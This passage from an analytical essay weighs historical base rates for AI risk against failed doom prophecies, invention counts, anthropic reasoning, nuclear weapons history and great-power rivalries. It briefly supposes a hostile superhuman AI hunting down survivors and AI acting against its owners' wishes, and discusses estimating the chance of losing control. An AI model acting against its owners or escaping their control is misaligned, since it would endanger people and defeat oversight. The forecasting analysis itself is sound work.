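A 2010 LessWrong post based an argument about AI on this record. Its author classed the "singularity", a runaway improvement in AI that remakes the world, with beliefs in the coming of a new world, whether good or evil. By the author's count, none of the many beliefs in that class has come true, and neither has any belief in nearly all-powerful beings. The author therefore gave superhuman AI a very low probability, and invited readers to find a convincing class in which it was likely or to explain when the outside view should be ignored.

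Several readers replied that the industrial revolution did bring a new world. But the class consists of predictions, so the revolution counts as a success only if someone predicted it. Yudkowsky answered by putting the author's scepticism in the class of beliefs that the future will be like the past, which he also scored at zero. He called this exchange "reference class tennis". His more serious point was that the outside view works when the past cases resemble the new one as closely as they resemble each other. A student who finished the last three essays a day or two before the deadline will probably finish the next one then too, but a prediction drawn from scripture and one drawn from computer science are much less alike than those essays.

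In a 2005 mailing-list discussion, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, one participant had already proposed a better version of the idea, which was to collect predictions of supposedly unprecedented events and count how many came true and how long they took. Another objected that if a class isn't obvious, nobody can make one up and call the result an outside view. The objection is fair, but such a count would still be more useful than the 0%, because it would include predictions of aircraft and Moon landings as well as the Last Judgement.

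The prophets' failed predictions are strong evidence that eclipses don't foretell the end of the world. They are also a reason to check arguments about AI with extra care, since people are evidently drawn to stories of doom and salvation. But they don't provide a probability for AI outcomes, because the prophets' methods have almost nothing in common with those behind AI forecasts.

### Experts' warnings of disaster

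The biologist Paul Ehrlich is the usual example of an expert who was wrong. His 1968 book *The Population Bomb* predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s and 1980s (*False Prophets of Doom*). World population has since grown from 3.5 billion to more than 8 billion without famine on that scale. The UN expects it to peak at just over 10 billion around 2080 (Reason, *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died*, 2026). In 1980, Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that resources would become scarcer. He lost and paid Simon $576.07 ten years later (Washington Examiner, *The dark legacy of Paul Ehrlich's Population Bomb*).

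Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) argues that Yudkowsky is making the same mistake as Ehrlich. It quotes Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich, who asked how many years the world has to go on before people admit that the reason for expecting its end was wrong. This is a good question about Ehrlich's prediction, because the population growth he feared took place and the famine did not follow. Yudkowsky's main claim is about what will happen if someone builds superhuman AI. Nobody has, so the years since he first made the claim haven't tested it. They do test what he says about timing. He once gave children conceived in 2022 only "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten, and most of them will reach that age in 2027 or 2028.

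Ehrlich underestimated how much more food farmers could grow. Plant breeders and farmers had years to respond to a slowly growing problem that everyone could see. People could also respond to AI's dangers in time if those dangers appear gradually and in a form that people can correct. This would be less likely if people could not recover from the first serious failure.

A count of predicted disasters that never happened also includes some that people worked to prevent. Before 2000, many computers stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. Firms and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. Countries that spent far less also had few problems, so the warning was probably both useful and exaggerated. The ozone layer is a clearer case. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans were destroying it, governments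 agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and the layer is now recovering.

Other warnings remain untested. Drexler warned that molecular machines able to copy themselves might consume all life on Earth and leave only "grey goo". Nobody has built such machines, so the world's survival isn't evidence that they would be safe.

Some warnings were roughly right. Lewis mocks a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, and points out that Covid-19 killed 7 million, but that figure covers only deaths that countries reported. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, which makes the prediction look much better than Lewis suggests.

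### The coffeepocalypse argument

In 2024 Scott Alexander replied to people who use a single failed warning as an argument about AI. He was responding to the claim that people once feared coffee, it turned out to be safe, and therefore AI will be safe too. He called this the "coffeepocalypse" argument and tried to find a version of it that worked.

The coffee example might be meant to illustrate a general rule that doomsday never comes. But nobody thought coffee would kill everyone, and predictions of mass death have sometimes come true, as with the Second World War and AIDS. The example might instead be meant to remind people how often they worry about nothing. That helps only if false alarms are more common than dangers people ignored, such as tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. Alexander doubted that anyone had shown, or could show, that false alarms are more common.

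Alexander also considered treating coffee as one small piece of evidence among many. But the speaker chose coffee by looking for a false alarm, and would have found one whether or not AI is dangerous, so the example doesn't change the odds that it is. A random sample of past fears would be more informative, but Alexander thought that even a fairly chosen single case would be weak evidence compared with the direct evidence about AI.

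He applied the same standard to an argument he had liked. Stuart Russell often tells how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that one expert was wrong to call something impossible, which is little evidence about whether superintelligence is possible. Coffee isn't a clear false alarm, because kings feared that people would plot revolution in coffee houses and some people did.

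Alexander is right about single examples, and Lewis's longer list has the same flaw, because he chose its members for having failed.

### Inventions that might have ended humanity

Freitas-Groff tried counting inventions instead of warnings. He went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked those he could imagine causing a near-extinction catastrophe. None of them did, so he needed a prior to get a probability above zero.

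He chose a distribution called Beta(0.5, 0.5), which works like Laplace's rule but starts with half an imaginary extinction and half an imaginary harmless invention instead of one of each. After *N* feared inventions and no extinctions, the estimate is:

**chance of extinction from the next feared invention = 0.5/(N + 1)**

Freitas-Groff's estimates for the first 50 years after an invention run from 0.61% to 6.33%, depending on how many past inventions count as threatening. The lowest comes from counting each threatening invention separately, which gives 81 cases (0.5/82, or about 0.6%). Grouping them into distinct categories leaves about nine and gives 5%. For the highest, he estimated what share of today's emerging technologies seem threatening and applied that share to the past, which implies about seven cases (0.5/8, or about 6%).

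The 0.5 in the formula is an assumption that the first feared invention had a 50% chance of ending humanity. The record only divides that guess by *N* + 1. The table shows the results for other starting guesses, each given the same weight as one observed invention.

| Chance given to the first feared invention | After 7 without extinction | After 81 without extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.3% | 0.61% |
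| 10% | 1.3% | 0.12% |
| 1% | 0.13% | 0.012% |

The estimate varies about tenfold with the choice of inventions and fiftyfold with the choice of prior. Few people would have given the first invention on such a list even odds of killing everyone. Freitas-Groff accepts that his prior makes the estimates too high and suggests treating them as roughly an upper bound.

The record alone rules out very little. If each of seven inventions had a 48% chance of ending humanity, humanity would still have a 1% chance of surviving them all. With 81 inventions, the same 1% threshold rules out a risk above about 5.5% per invention. But a list that long has to include weaker threats, which makes it a worse guide to superhuman AI.

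Counting only extinctions also discards information. Nuclear weapons count as harmless despite several near misses, and even Lewis makes an exception for them as the one technology that could have caused an existential catastrophe. A particle collider at Brookhaven in the US also counts as harmless. Before it opened in 2000, physicists had to consider whether its collisions might create a black hole or a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. They found good reasons in physics to think it was safe, which were far better evidence than any list of earlier machines.

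Freitas-Groff used the same method to estimate how often inventions transform the world as much as writing or the industrial revolution did. He got about 1% for historic inventions in general and 18% for those that might have seemed transformative in advance. The prior matters less here because some inventions did transform the world, though he still had to decide which ones to count.

### Threats that scientists have measured

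Freitas-Groff's estimates are far lower for threats whose risk someone has calculated from data or physical models. None exceeds 0.056% over 50 years, and the arithmetic mean is about 0.005%. He gives this class more weight than the inventions, arguing that AI is one more thing that people say could cause extinction, and that killing nearly everyone is hard whatever the cause.

| Threat | Chance per year | Chance over 50 years |
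|---|---|---|
| Bioterrorism | 1 in 89,000 | 0.056% |
| Biological warfare | 1 in 380,000 | 0.013% |
| Synthetic biology | 1 in 1 million | 0.005% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 2 million | 0.0025% |

The first two rows are for attacks that kill 8 billion people. The other two also count a permanent collapse of civilisation.

Some of these figures are extrapolations rather than measurements. The one for bioterrorism, for example, assumes that deaths follow a power law, in which attacks ten times as deadly are rarer by a constant factor, and extends that pattern from small attacks to one that kills everyone. The figures for space are firmer, but Freitas-Groff seems to have entered some of them wrongly. He puts the yearly chance of an impact by an asteroid more than 10 kilometres wide at 1 in 1.5 million, which would mean one every 1.5 million years on average, but the impact that killed the dinosaurs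 was 66 million years ago. The number was probably a chance per century. Correcting it would lower the mean but leave the maximum unchanged.

Humanity's age puts an upper limit on the total risk of extinction from natural causes, including unknown ones. If the yearly risk is *μ*, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*μt*). Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, applied this formula to the 200,000 years or more that *Homo sapiens* has existed. With a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. It is probably below 1 in 87,000, which is about 0.06% over 50 years. They stress that this limit does not apply to dangers our ancestors never faced, and superhuman AI is one of those.

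Accidents may also be a poor guide to the risk from an agent such as AI. Even a terrible asteroid impact or epidemic would probably leave survivors on remote islands or in well-stocked shelters, but an AI that wanted everyone dead could look for those people and adapt to their defences. Freitas-Groff therefore thinks the estimates are probably too low for AI. He notes that they could also be too high, because scientists have established that asteroids can cause mass extinctions and nobody has established the same about AI. The first consideration seems stronger for an AI that is already superhuman and hostile, while the lack of established evidence is a reason to doubt that such an AI will exist.

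### Nobody records an extinction

If an earlier invention had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it, so every list of feared inventions will show no extinctions, however dangerous the inventions were. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that historical records therefore systematically underestimate catastrophes that destroy observers. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, make the same point about the Earth's survival. If intelligent life takes 4.6 billion years to evolve, it will always find that its planet has lasted that long, even if most planets like it are sterilised every thousand years.

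People disagree about how much survivorship bias weakens this record. Suppose seven feared inventions each had a 50% chance of ending humanity, or each had a 1% chance. The chance of surviving all seven is 0.8% in the first case and 93% in the second. To an outside observer who was never at risk, humanity's survival would favour the lower risk by about 120 to 1. But one might argue that humans learn nothing from their survival, because they could not have observed anything else.

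Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the human should agree with the Martian. People should base their beliefs on the evidence they have, even if they couldn't have had different evidence. Survival was much more likely if the risk was low, so it is evidence of low risk. Thomas accepts that survivorship bias is real in other cases. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns nothing about the diet from the fact that none of them died of a heart attack before 100. If the researcher had picked the ten at random when they were young and all had reached 100, the diet would look very healthy.

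Thomas's argument seems right, but even if it is wrong, the bias is limited. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled how long a species might take to become able to study its own past. In their simplest model, correcting for the bias raised their limits on natural risk by less than a factor of two. If extinction usually came within a thousand years, most of the few species that survived long enough to do science would have developed it quickly and would see a short history, whereas humans see a long one. The correction becomes large only if species need a nearly fixed time of about 200,000 years to develop science, which they consider implausible.

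The effect, whatever its size, applies only to events that would leave nobody to record them. It can't excuse Ehrlich's failed prediction, since survivors would have written about a famine that killed hundreds of millions. *We've been fine before so we'll be fine again is a fallacy* extends the effect to lesser crises, but a disaster that killed half of humanity would still leave billions of witnesses. The effect does apply to religious prophecies of the end of the world. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* suggests that, for all anyone knows, doomsday preachers may be good at predicting it. At most one of them could ever be right, and anyone alive to calculate their success rate would also find that it was zero, but such a long record of failures was not guaranteed. If each prophecy had even a 10% chance of coming true, the world would have had about a 1 in 38,000 chance of outlasting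 a hundred of them.

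## Nuclear weapons

The history of nuclear weapons contains much more evidence than a count of extinctions, which would class them as harmless. Forecasters take four different numbers from that history. Stuart Russell and others who distrust expert dismissals of AI point to how quickly the bomb arrived. AI Impacts measured how large a jump it was over earlier explosives. Nuclear forecasters estimate how often states will use nuclear weapons in war, and writers on AI governance look at how many states acquired them.

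All four numbers come from a single technology, and one case can show that something is possible but not how often it happens. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) recommends treating the history as "a detailed account of another traveller’s journey in a nearby land" and studying it alongside other projects, such as radar and the space race.

### From "moonshine" to Hiroshima

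Szilard thought of the chain reaction in September 1933, within days of Rutherford dismissing atomic power as "moonshine", but he didn't know which element would sustain one. Enrico Fermi's team in Rome split uranium atoms in 1934 and mistook the fragments for new, heavier elements. The German chemist Otto Hahn didn't discover this splitting, called nuclear fission, until December 1938. After the news got out, three physicists independently saw within about a week that a chain reaction might be possible.

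| Starting point | Years until August 1945 |
|---|---|
| Szilard's idea, 1933 | 12 |
| Discovery of fission, December 1938 | 6.5 |
| Full American commitment, September 1942 | 3 |

To turn these waiting times into a date for AI, a forecaster has to decide which event in AI corresponds to the discovery of fission. If it was the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models, a 6.5-year wait expired around the end of 2023. If it was the release of ChatGPT, the wait expires in mid-2029. If AGI still needs a discovery that nobody has made, the wait hasn't started.

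Experts both overestimated and underestimated what an atomic bomb would require. In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin put the critical mass, the smallest amount of uranium that could explode, at 44 tons. Nine months later Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated "a pound or two". The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kg, though it would have worked with less than half of that. In 1941 a British government committee estimated that a plant making ten bombs a year would cost $20 million, but the American plants cost more than 40 times as much. Cotra's anchors for AI differ by even larger factors for a similar reason. In both cases, people were estimating how much of something would be enough before anyone had made the technology work.

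The wait also depended on how much governments were willing to spend. The United States spent over a hundred times as much in the last three years of its programme as in the first three. All five major powers of the Second World War tried to develop a bomb, but only the American programme, with substantial British help, succeeded before the war ended. Germany started early but gave the work low priority from 1942 and never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. The short wait therefore comes from the one programme that succeeded, which was exceptionally well funded. It shows what is possible once a government commits itself, but is much weaker evidence of how soon a government will do so.

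Szilard is also the usual example of a person who saw a dangerous technology coming and acted in time. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a study by Katja Grace meant to check this story for lessons about AI. Ord's account supports the part about foresight, but Szilard had mixed success in acting on it. He persuaded Fermi not to publish the finding that graphite works well in a reactor. German scientists had got this wrong and never corrected the mistake. But he couldn't stop a team in Paris from publishing evidence for the chain reaction in the spring of 1939. A week after the team's second paper, Germany held a secret meeting on fission.

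### The size of the jump

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* measures each explosive by the amount of TNT needed to match one kilogram of it. Relative to the trend from gunpowder to the strongest chemical explosive before 1945, the first nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress, one of the largest jumps in the group's study of 37 trends. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, reports that no explosive in 1940 was even twice as powerful as TNT, while the best in 1945 was 4,500 times as powerful.

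The jump disappears if we measure cost instead. In 2014 dollars, an additional Nagasaki-type bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, while TNT itself cost about $10,400 per ton. Including development costs raises the bomb's figure to $111,000. The comparison somewhat favors TNT, because its price leaves out the casings and the roughly 2,000 bomber loads needed to match one bomb. Deaths per raid didn't jump either. Firebombing killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo in March 1945. The Hiroshima bomb killed about 70,000 at once and 140,000 in total within five months.

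Neither measure gives a useful forecast for AI. The jump equaled 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate mainly because explosives had improved slowly, doubling in power about once every six centuries. METR's time horizon for AI, by contrast, doubles within months.

Yudkowsky's comparison between AI and nuclear physics is about something else, as Grace points out. It concerns the moment when a pile of uranium goes from almost inert to extremely reactive. Suppose that each fission causes *k* more fissions on average. If *k* is below 1, one initial fission leads to a limited total:

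**total fissions = 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)**

If each fission causes *k* more on average, a chain started by one fission averages 10 fissions, including the first, when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99, and 1,000 when it is 0.999. When *k* is above 1, the reaction grows until something stops it. Adding a small amount of uranium can therefore make the reaction much larger. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves itself could cross a similar threshold if each improvement led to more than one further improvement of the same size.

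The chain-reaction analogy describes a mechanism, not a base rate, so its relevance depends on whether AI research works that way. Fermi's team measured the neutron multiplication factor, *k*, as they built the first reactor in 1942, and they predicted when it would cross 1. Nobody has measured an equivalent for AI research. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is consistent with a value above or below 1.

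### Eighty-one years without use in war

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Counting through the end of 2026, that is 81 calendar years without use, so Laplace's rule gives a 1/83 (1.2%) chance of use in 2027 and a 74/156 (47%) chance of at least one use in the 74 years from 2027 to 2100.

The count starts just after the only two uses, which may seem wrong. Sevilla and Erdil have a rule for records that begin at the first event. Such a record was certain to contain that event, so the event is no evidence of how often others happen. With this rule, their formula gives 48% by 2100, almost the same answer.

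The starting assumption matters more. Davidson's method gives a 0.55% chance for 2027 and a 29% chance by 2100 if the first-trial probability is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 2. Nuclear forecasters have mostly given numbers close to these.

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey, of 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, and collects earlier ones, including a 2005 survey by the office of US senator Richard Lugar. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* combines history with the views of experts and forecasters. Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022) reports the views of professional forecasters after the invasion of Ukraine.

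| Estimate | Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, end of 2026 | Any use in war | 1.2% |
| Lugar survey, 2005 | A nuclear attack | 2.2% |
| Nuclear experts, 1997 | Any use in combat | 0.68% |
| Rethink Priorities | Nuclear war | 1.1% |
| Metaculus | Full-scale nuclear war starting in 2022 | 0.35% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | More than 10 million deaths | about 0.25% |
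| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | More than 10 million deaths | about 0.05% |

The last two rows convert median forecasts of 5% and 1% by 2045. Medians understate how much forecasters disagree. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in the following month from a Russian nuclear weapon over London, and their answers ranged from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

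Past forecasts of nuclear war are also hard to evaluate. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, re-examined forecasts from 1997. Proliferation experts had given an 11% chance of nuclear use within 25 years, and other forecasters 18%. The experts scored better because no nuclear weapon was used, but they would have scored worse if one had been. Nobody can tell from a single period without nuclear use which group estimated the risk more accurately.

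### Near misses

Some people think the absence of nuclear war makes it easy to underestimate how lucky the world was. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet naval officer Vasili Arkhipov reportedly refused to agree to launch a nuclear torpedo. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, on duty at a Soviet warning centre, correctly judged that a report of incoming American missiles was false. One published list has 16 such incidents and another has 60.

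A longer list seems to imply a higher risk, but simply counting incidents adds almost nothing. Suppose there have been *n* near misses in 81 years, and none led to nuclear use. Applying Laplace's rule to each step gives:

**chance of use next year = (n + 1)/83 × 1/(n + 2)**

With 16 near misses on the list, the estimated chance of another next year is 20% and the chance that it ends in nuclear use is 5.6%, which gives a 1.1% chance of nuclear use next year. With 60, the figures are 73% and 1.6%, which give 1.2%. A longer list raises the estimated chance of a near miss but lowers the estimated chance that one ends in use, so the overall risk barely changes.

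Near misses are informative only if someone can judge how close each came. If each of the 16 had a 5% chance of ending in nuclear use, the world had a 44% chance of getting through all of them. If each had a 20% chance, the world's chance was less than 3%. The world's survival is therefore some evidence that most were less close than they sound, though one or two may have been very close.

People's judgements of how close the world came to nuclear war also follow their general views. In Tetlock and colleagues' 1997 sample, forecasters who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile counted many more close calls in the Cold War and expected more risk over the next century. They may have been right, but their counts were not independent evidence that deterrence was fragile.

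### From one bomb to mass death

Nuclear weapons could be used without causing a catastrophe. Williams and colleagues asked how forecasts of a nuclear catastrophe killing 10 million people by 2045 would change if a state deliberately detonated a weapon, other than in a test, before 2030. The median expert's estimate rose fourfold and the median superforecaster's nearly sevenfold. Multiplying the original medians of 5% and 1% by these factors gives about 20% and 7%, so most of them still expected the world to avoid such a catastrophe.

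Multiplying a 1.2% yearly chance of nuclear use by a 20% chance that use leads to 10 million deaths gives 0.24%, close to the experts' direct estimate. For extinction or permanent collapse from nuclear weapons, Freitas-Groff used an estimate of 1 in 2 million a year, about 5,000 times lower than 0.24%. Using the 47% figure as a precedent for existential risk from AI ignores both the step from nuclear use to 10 million deaths and the step from there to extinction.

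The bomb's builders considered the risk of extinction. In 1942 Edward Teller worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere and burn the planet. He and his colleagues calculated that it couldn't. Ord gives them credit for checking but thinks the check was too weak, because secrecy prevented outside review. In 1954 scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the first bombs, predicted that a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, would release as much energy as 5 million tons of TNT. The explosion was three times as large because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not add to it.

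In 2025 Max Tegmark and three colleagues used this episode as a model for AI. They proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of a powerful AI, named after Arthur Compton, the physicist who oversaw the 1942 calculations. The proposal is reasonable but would be difficult to carry out, because known physics could answer Teller's question, while no theory of AI training is good enough to give a comparable answer about control.

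### How far the bomb spread

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The National Interest's *The End of Nuclear Proliferation?* gives the forecast as 10 to 20 new nuclear states by 1975, and counts only two, Israel and India. China also tested a bomb in 1964, which brings the total to three. Experts in the Lugar survey later expected up to seven new nuclear states by 2016, but there have been none since North Korea's first test in 2006. Yusuf's *Predicting Proliferation* (2009) reviewed forecasts made since the start of the Cold War and found them persistently inaccurate and mostly too pessimistic, particularly those by independent experts.

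Nine states have nuclear weapons now, and South Africa built a few and later dismantled them. Six of these ten states got the bomb between 1945 and 1969, about one every four years. The other four have gotten it since 1970, about one every 14 years.

Kennedy's forecast was conditional on governments failing to act, so the slower spread doesn't prove that he misjudged the danger. Experts also showed some skill at predicting proliferation. Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which states would openly become nuclear powers. Forecasters overestimated the spread on average, but specialists did so less than others. When specialists put the chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for everyone else. Specialists also did better than a forecaster who had known the true base rates in advance would have.

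The first attempt at international control failed. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, with inspections and with penalties that no state could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. By the end of the year the plan had no chance of being adopted, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

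The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty required much less. It let the five states that had already tested a bomb keep their weapons, and the others that joined promised not to build any. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* compares the early treaty to "a white picket fence" because it lacked effective verification, and France, China and several states with active weapons programmes stayed out. CSIS's *Toward a More Proliferated World?* credits the slow spread to treaties, American promises to defend allies, and sanctions on states caught seeking weapons. It casts doubt on whether this will last. Sokolski (2021) notes that four nuclear-armed states are now outside the treaty.

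Governments have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries for more than half a century, starting with a weak Non-Proliferation Treaty. That is good evidence against the claim that controlling a dangerous technology never works. But governments failed to stop the leading powers from building the weapons, and those powers' arsenals kept growing for years after the treaty. If the main danger from AI comes from whoever builds the most capable system, the relevant precedent is the failed Baruch Plan.

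Secrecy delayed the spread of nuclear weapons less than control did. Ord estimates that important ideas from the British and American programmes leaked within two months to two years, and that spying brought the first Soviet bomb forward by one or two years. He concludes that an AI developer shouldn't plan to build a powerful system first and then use its lead to make the system safe, because the lead may be gone by then.

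### Uranium, chips and model weights

The case for controlling AI as states control nuclear weapons depends mostly on hardware. Both technologies have a bottleneck that governments can monitor. Separating bomb-grade uranium took about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments should track advanced AI chips much as they track fissile material. Yudkowsky and Soares went further in their 2025 book and suggested that nobody should own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

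In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor rejected this approach, arguing that limits would become harder to enforce because knowledge of how to build powerful models is already widespread and the cost of reaching any given ability keeps falling. Epoch AI's data support the claim about cost. They suggest that algorithms become three times as efficient every year, and at that rate a model that needs a given amount of computation today will need less than half a per cent of it in five years. The critical mass of uranium, by contrast, hasn't changed since 1945. Enriching uranium did become much easier when engineers got centrifuges to work after the war, but the treaty survived.

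A more serious difference is that AI models are easier to copy than nuclear weapons. Soviet spies collected perhaps 10,000 pages on the American bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and factories before it could test one. Someone who steals an AI model's weights (the numbers that training produces) has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it.

It is also harder to see what others are doing with AI than with nuclear weapons. American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the first Soviet test within days. A large data centre is visible from space and uses a great deal of electricity, but observers can't tell from this whether it is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need access to the chips or the company's records.

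Windows on Theory's *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* calls the bomb "purely a device of death". A state that gives up nuclear weapons can still have nuclear power and medicine, and the 1968 treaty included a promise of access to both. The same AI model can write software, tutor children and help plan an attack, so a limit on capable models deprives the public of much more than a limit on warheads does. Supporters of control can reply that reactors and bombs share materials too, and that inspectors have decades of practice in telling peaceful uses from military ones.

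The Manhattan Project was a government programme that cost 0.4% of US GDP in its most expensive year. Private companies lead the work on AI, and just four of them plan to invest a little over 2% of GDP in 2026. A government can regulate a company at home far more easily than it can restrain a rival state, which should make control easier. But companies earn money from each new model, and limits on AI will face opposition from their investors and customers that limits on plutonium did not.

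*Reflections on Making the Atomic Bomb* argues that without the Manhattan Project the bomb would have come several years later, probably in several countries at about the same time, and that even a successful pause in AI could likewise leave many developers with similar abilities at once. This is plausible if only the leader pauses, but it doesn't apply to an agreement that also binds the others, which is what Baruch was trying to get.

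For forecasts of harm, the most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI is that a bomb has no goals. Nuclear peace has depended on leaders who expected to die in a nuclear war, and on officers like Petrov who could refuse to pass on an alarm. That record is useful evidence about AI used as a weapon by states, because the same kinds of people would decide whether to use it. It provides no estimate of the risk from AI that acts against its owners' wishes.

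## Rising powers and wars between great powers

Even if AI stays under human control, it could make one great power much stronger than another, and the one falling behind might go to war to prevent that. People who worry about this are usually thinking of the United States and China. They look to past cases where one state threatened to overtake another. By the best-known count, 12 of 16 such rivalries ended in war.

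It isn't obvious which country AI would favour. A RAND report summarised by geopolitic.ro (2025) includes one scenario in which many developers build AGI and America's rivals gain, especially China, and another in which development is centralised and the United States pulls far ahead. By late 2026 the strongest public models were American, and the best openly released Chinese ones were some months behind. Mazarr reports in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that American officials think the United States is ahead and can stay there, while most Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

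### Allison's sixteen rivalries

The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison calls the danger "Thucydides's Trap", after the Greek historian who blamed a war between Athens and Sparta on Sparta's fear of Athens's rise. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* describes his 16 cases since the late fifteenth century. The four that avoided war were Portugal and Spain in the 1490s, Britain and the United States in the early twentieth century, the Cold War, and Germany's rise in Europe since 1990. Portugal and Spain were both short of money for another war, and the pope, who drew the first line dividing their overseas claims, could excommunicate either king.

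Allison's team searched standard histories for every case in which historians described a major rising power threatening to displace a major ruling one. Where the histories disagreed, the team followed *The New Cambridge Modern History*. It counted a conflict as a war if it killed at least 1,000 people in a year. The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* argues that selection bias isn't a problem because the team tried to include every case rather than a sample.

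That defence works only if the histories mention every shift in power, but historians are more likely to describe a rising state as a threat if a war followed. China's economy overtook Japan's in 2010 without a war, but that case isn't among the 16. If the list omits eight peaceful transitions, the rate of war falls from 75% to 50%.

The team also did not define "rising" and "ruling" in a way that others could apply, as a replication project at New York University points out, so several cases are open to dispute. *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020) reviews a book by Steve Chan that criticises Allison at length. One reviewer, Jack Levy, agrees with Chan that the First World War was not mainly a contest between Britain and Germany. Their naval race was largely over by 1912, and Germany feared Russia more. Japan's inclusion as a challenger to the United States is also odd,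 since its economy in 1941 was about a fifth the size of America's.

Removing both cases changes the rate only from 75% to 71%. A stricter definition changes it much more. Chan accepts just one clear transition, from Britain to the United States, and it was peaceful. Levy would add England overtaking the Dutch and France overtaking Spain, which both involved wars.

The list also has no control group. Only six of the 95 wars between states since 1816 meet Allison's criteria, so most wars have other causes. But that doesn't show how often rivals fight when neither is overtaking the other. European great powers were at war with one another in most years of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, so a 75% rate of war over several decades might have been normal for any two of them.

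Hanania's *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics* adds that Allison leaves out other causes of war. Nuclear weapons are the most important omission. Only two of the 16 rivalries took place in the nuclear age, and neither led to war. Laplace's rule gives a 72% chance that the next rivalry leads to war if we count all 16, and 25% if we count only those two.

### Power transition theory

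The political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out a more careful version of the idea in 1958, long before Allison. He argued that the strongest state sets up an international order that suits itself and its allies. A state that dislikes this order can do little about it while it is weak, but war becomes likely when it approaches the leader in strength. Later researchers defined this point as reaching 80% of the leader's power.

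Whether China has passed the 80% threshold depends on how power is measured. Its economy is about two thirds the size of America's at market exchange rates, but larger than America's after adjusting for differences in prices.

Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the theory in *The War Ledger* (1980). Among the leading powers since 1860, they found major wars only where one state was overtaking another, and in only half of those cases. This is better evidence than Allison's because it includes a comparison group, but it rests on just four wars. Levy and Chan doubt that two of them, the Franco-Prussian and Russo-Japanese wars, had anything to do with leadership of the world order. Woosang Kim later included allies' strength and found that war was more likely between evenly matched sides, but that overtaking made no clear difference.

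The theory's supporters also disagree about timing. Organski expected the challenger to attack before it caught up. He and Kugler later found that it attacked afterwards, but in 2000 a book by Ronald Tammen, Kugler and others again put the greatest risk before the overtaking. Levy points out that a challenger has good reason to wait until it is stronger, and a declining leader to attack early.

The theory applies only to dissatisfied challengers, and there is no accepted way to measure dissatisfaction. Researchers have tried comparing countries' alliances and borrowing costs. Without an accepted measure, people may infer that the United States was satisfied in 1900 from the fact that it didn't fight Britain. Forecasts about China have the same problem. Chan thinks China has mostly accepted the existing order, while NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, considers Chinese and American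 goals fundamentally at odds.

### The chance of war over 25 years

To compare Allison's figure with other base rates, we need to spread it over time. If a transition lasts 50 years and the risk is the same each year:

**chance of war each year = 1 − 0.25^(1/50) = 2.7%**

Over 25 years this comes to 50%, assuming that a transition lasts 50 years, which is a guess. The 25-year figure would be 75% if a transition lasted 25 years and 29% if it lasted 100.

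The alternative is to ignore rising powers and count wars between any great powers. The last was in Korea, where Chinese and American troops fought until 1953. By Laplace's rule, 73 years without another such war imply a 25% chance of one in the next 25 years.

| Basis | Next year | Next 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Allison's 12 wars in 16 rivalries, over 50 years | 2.7% | 50% |
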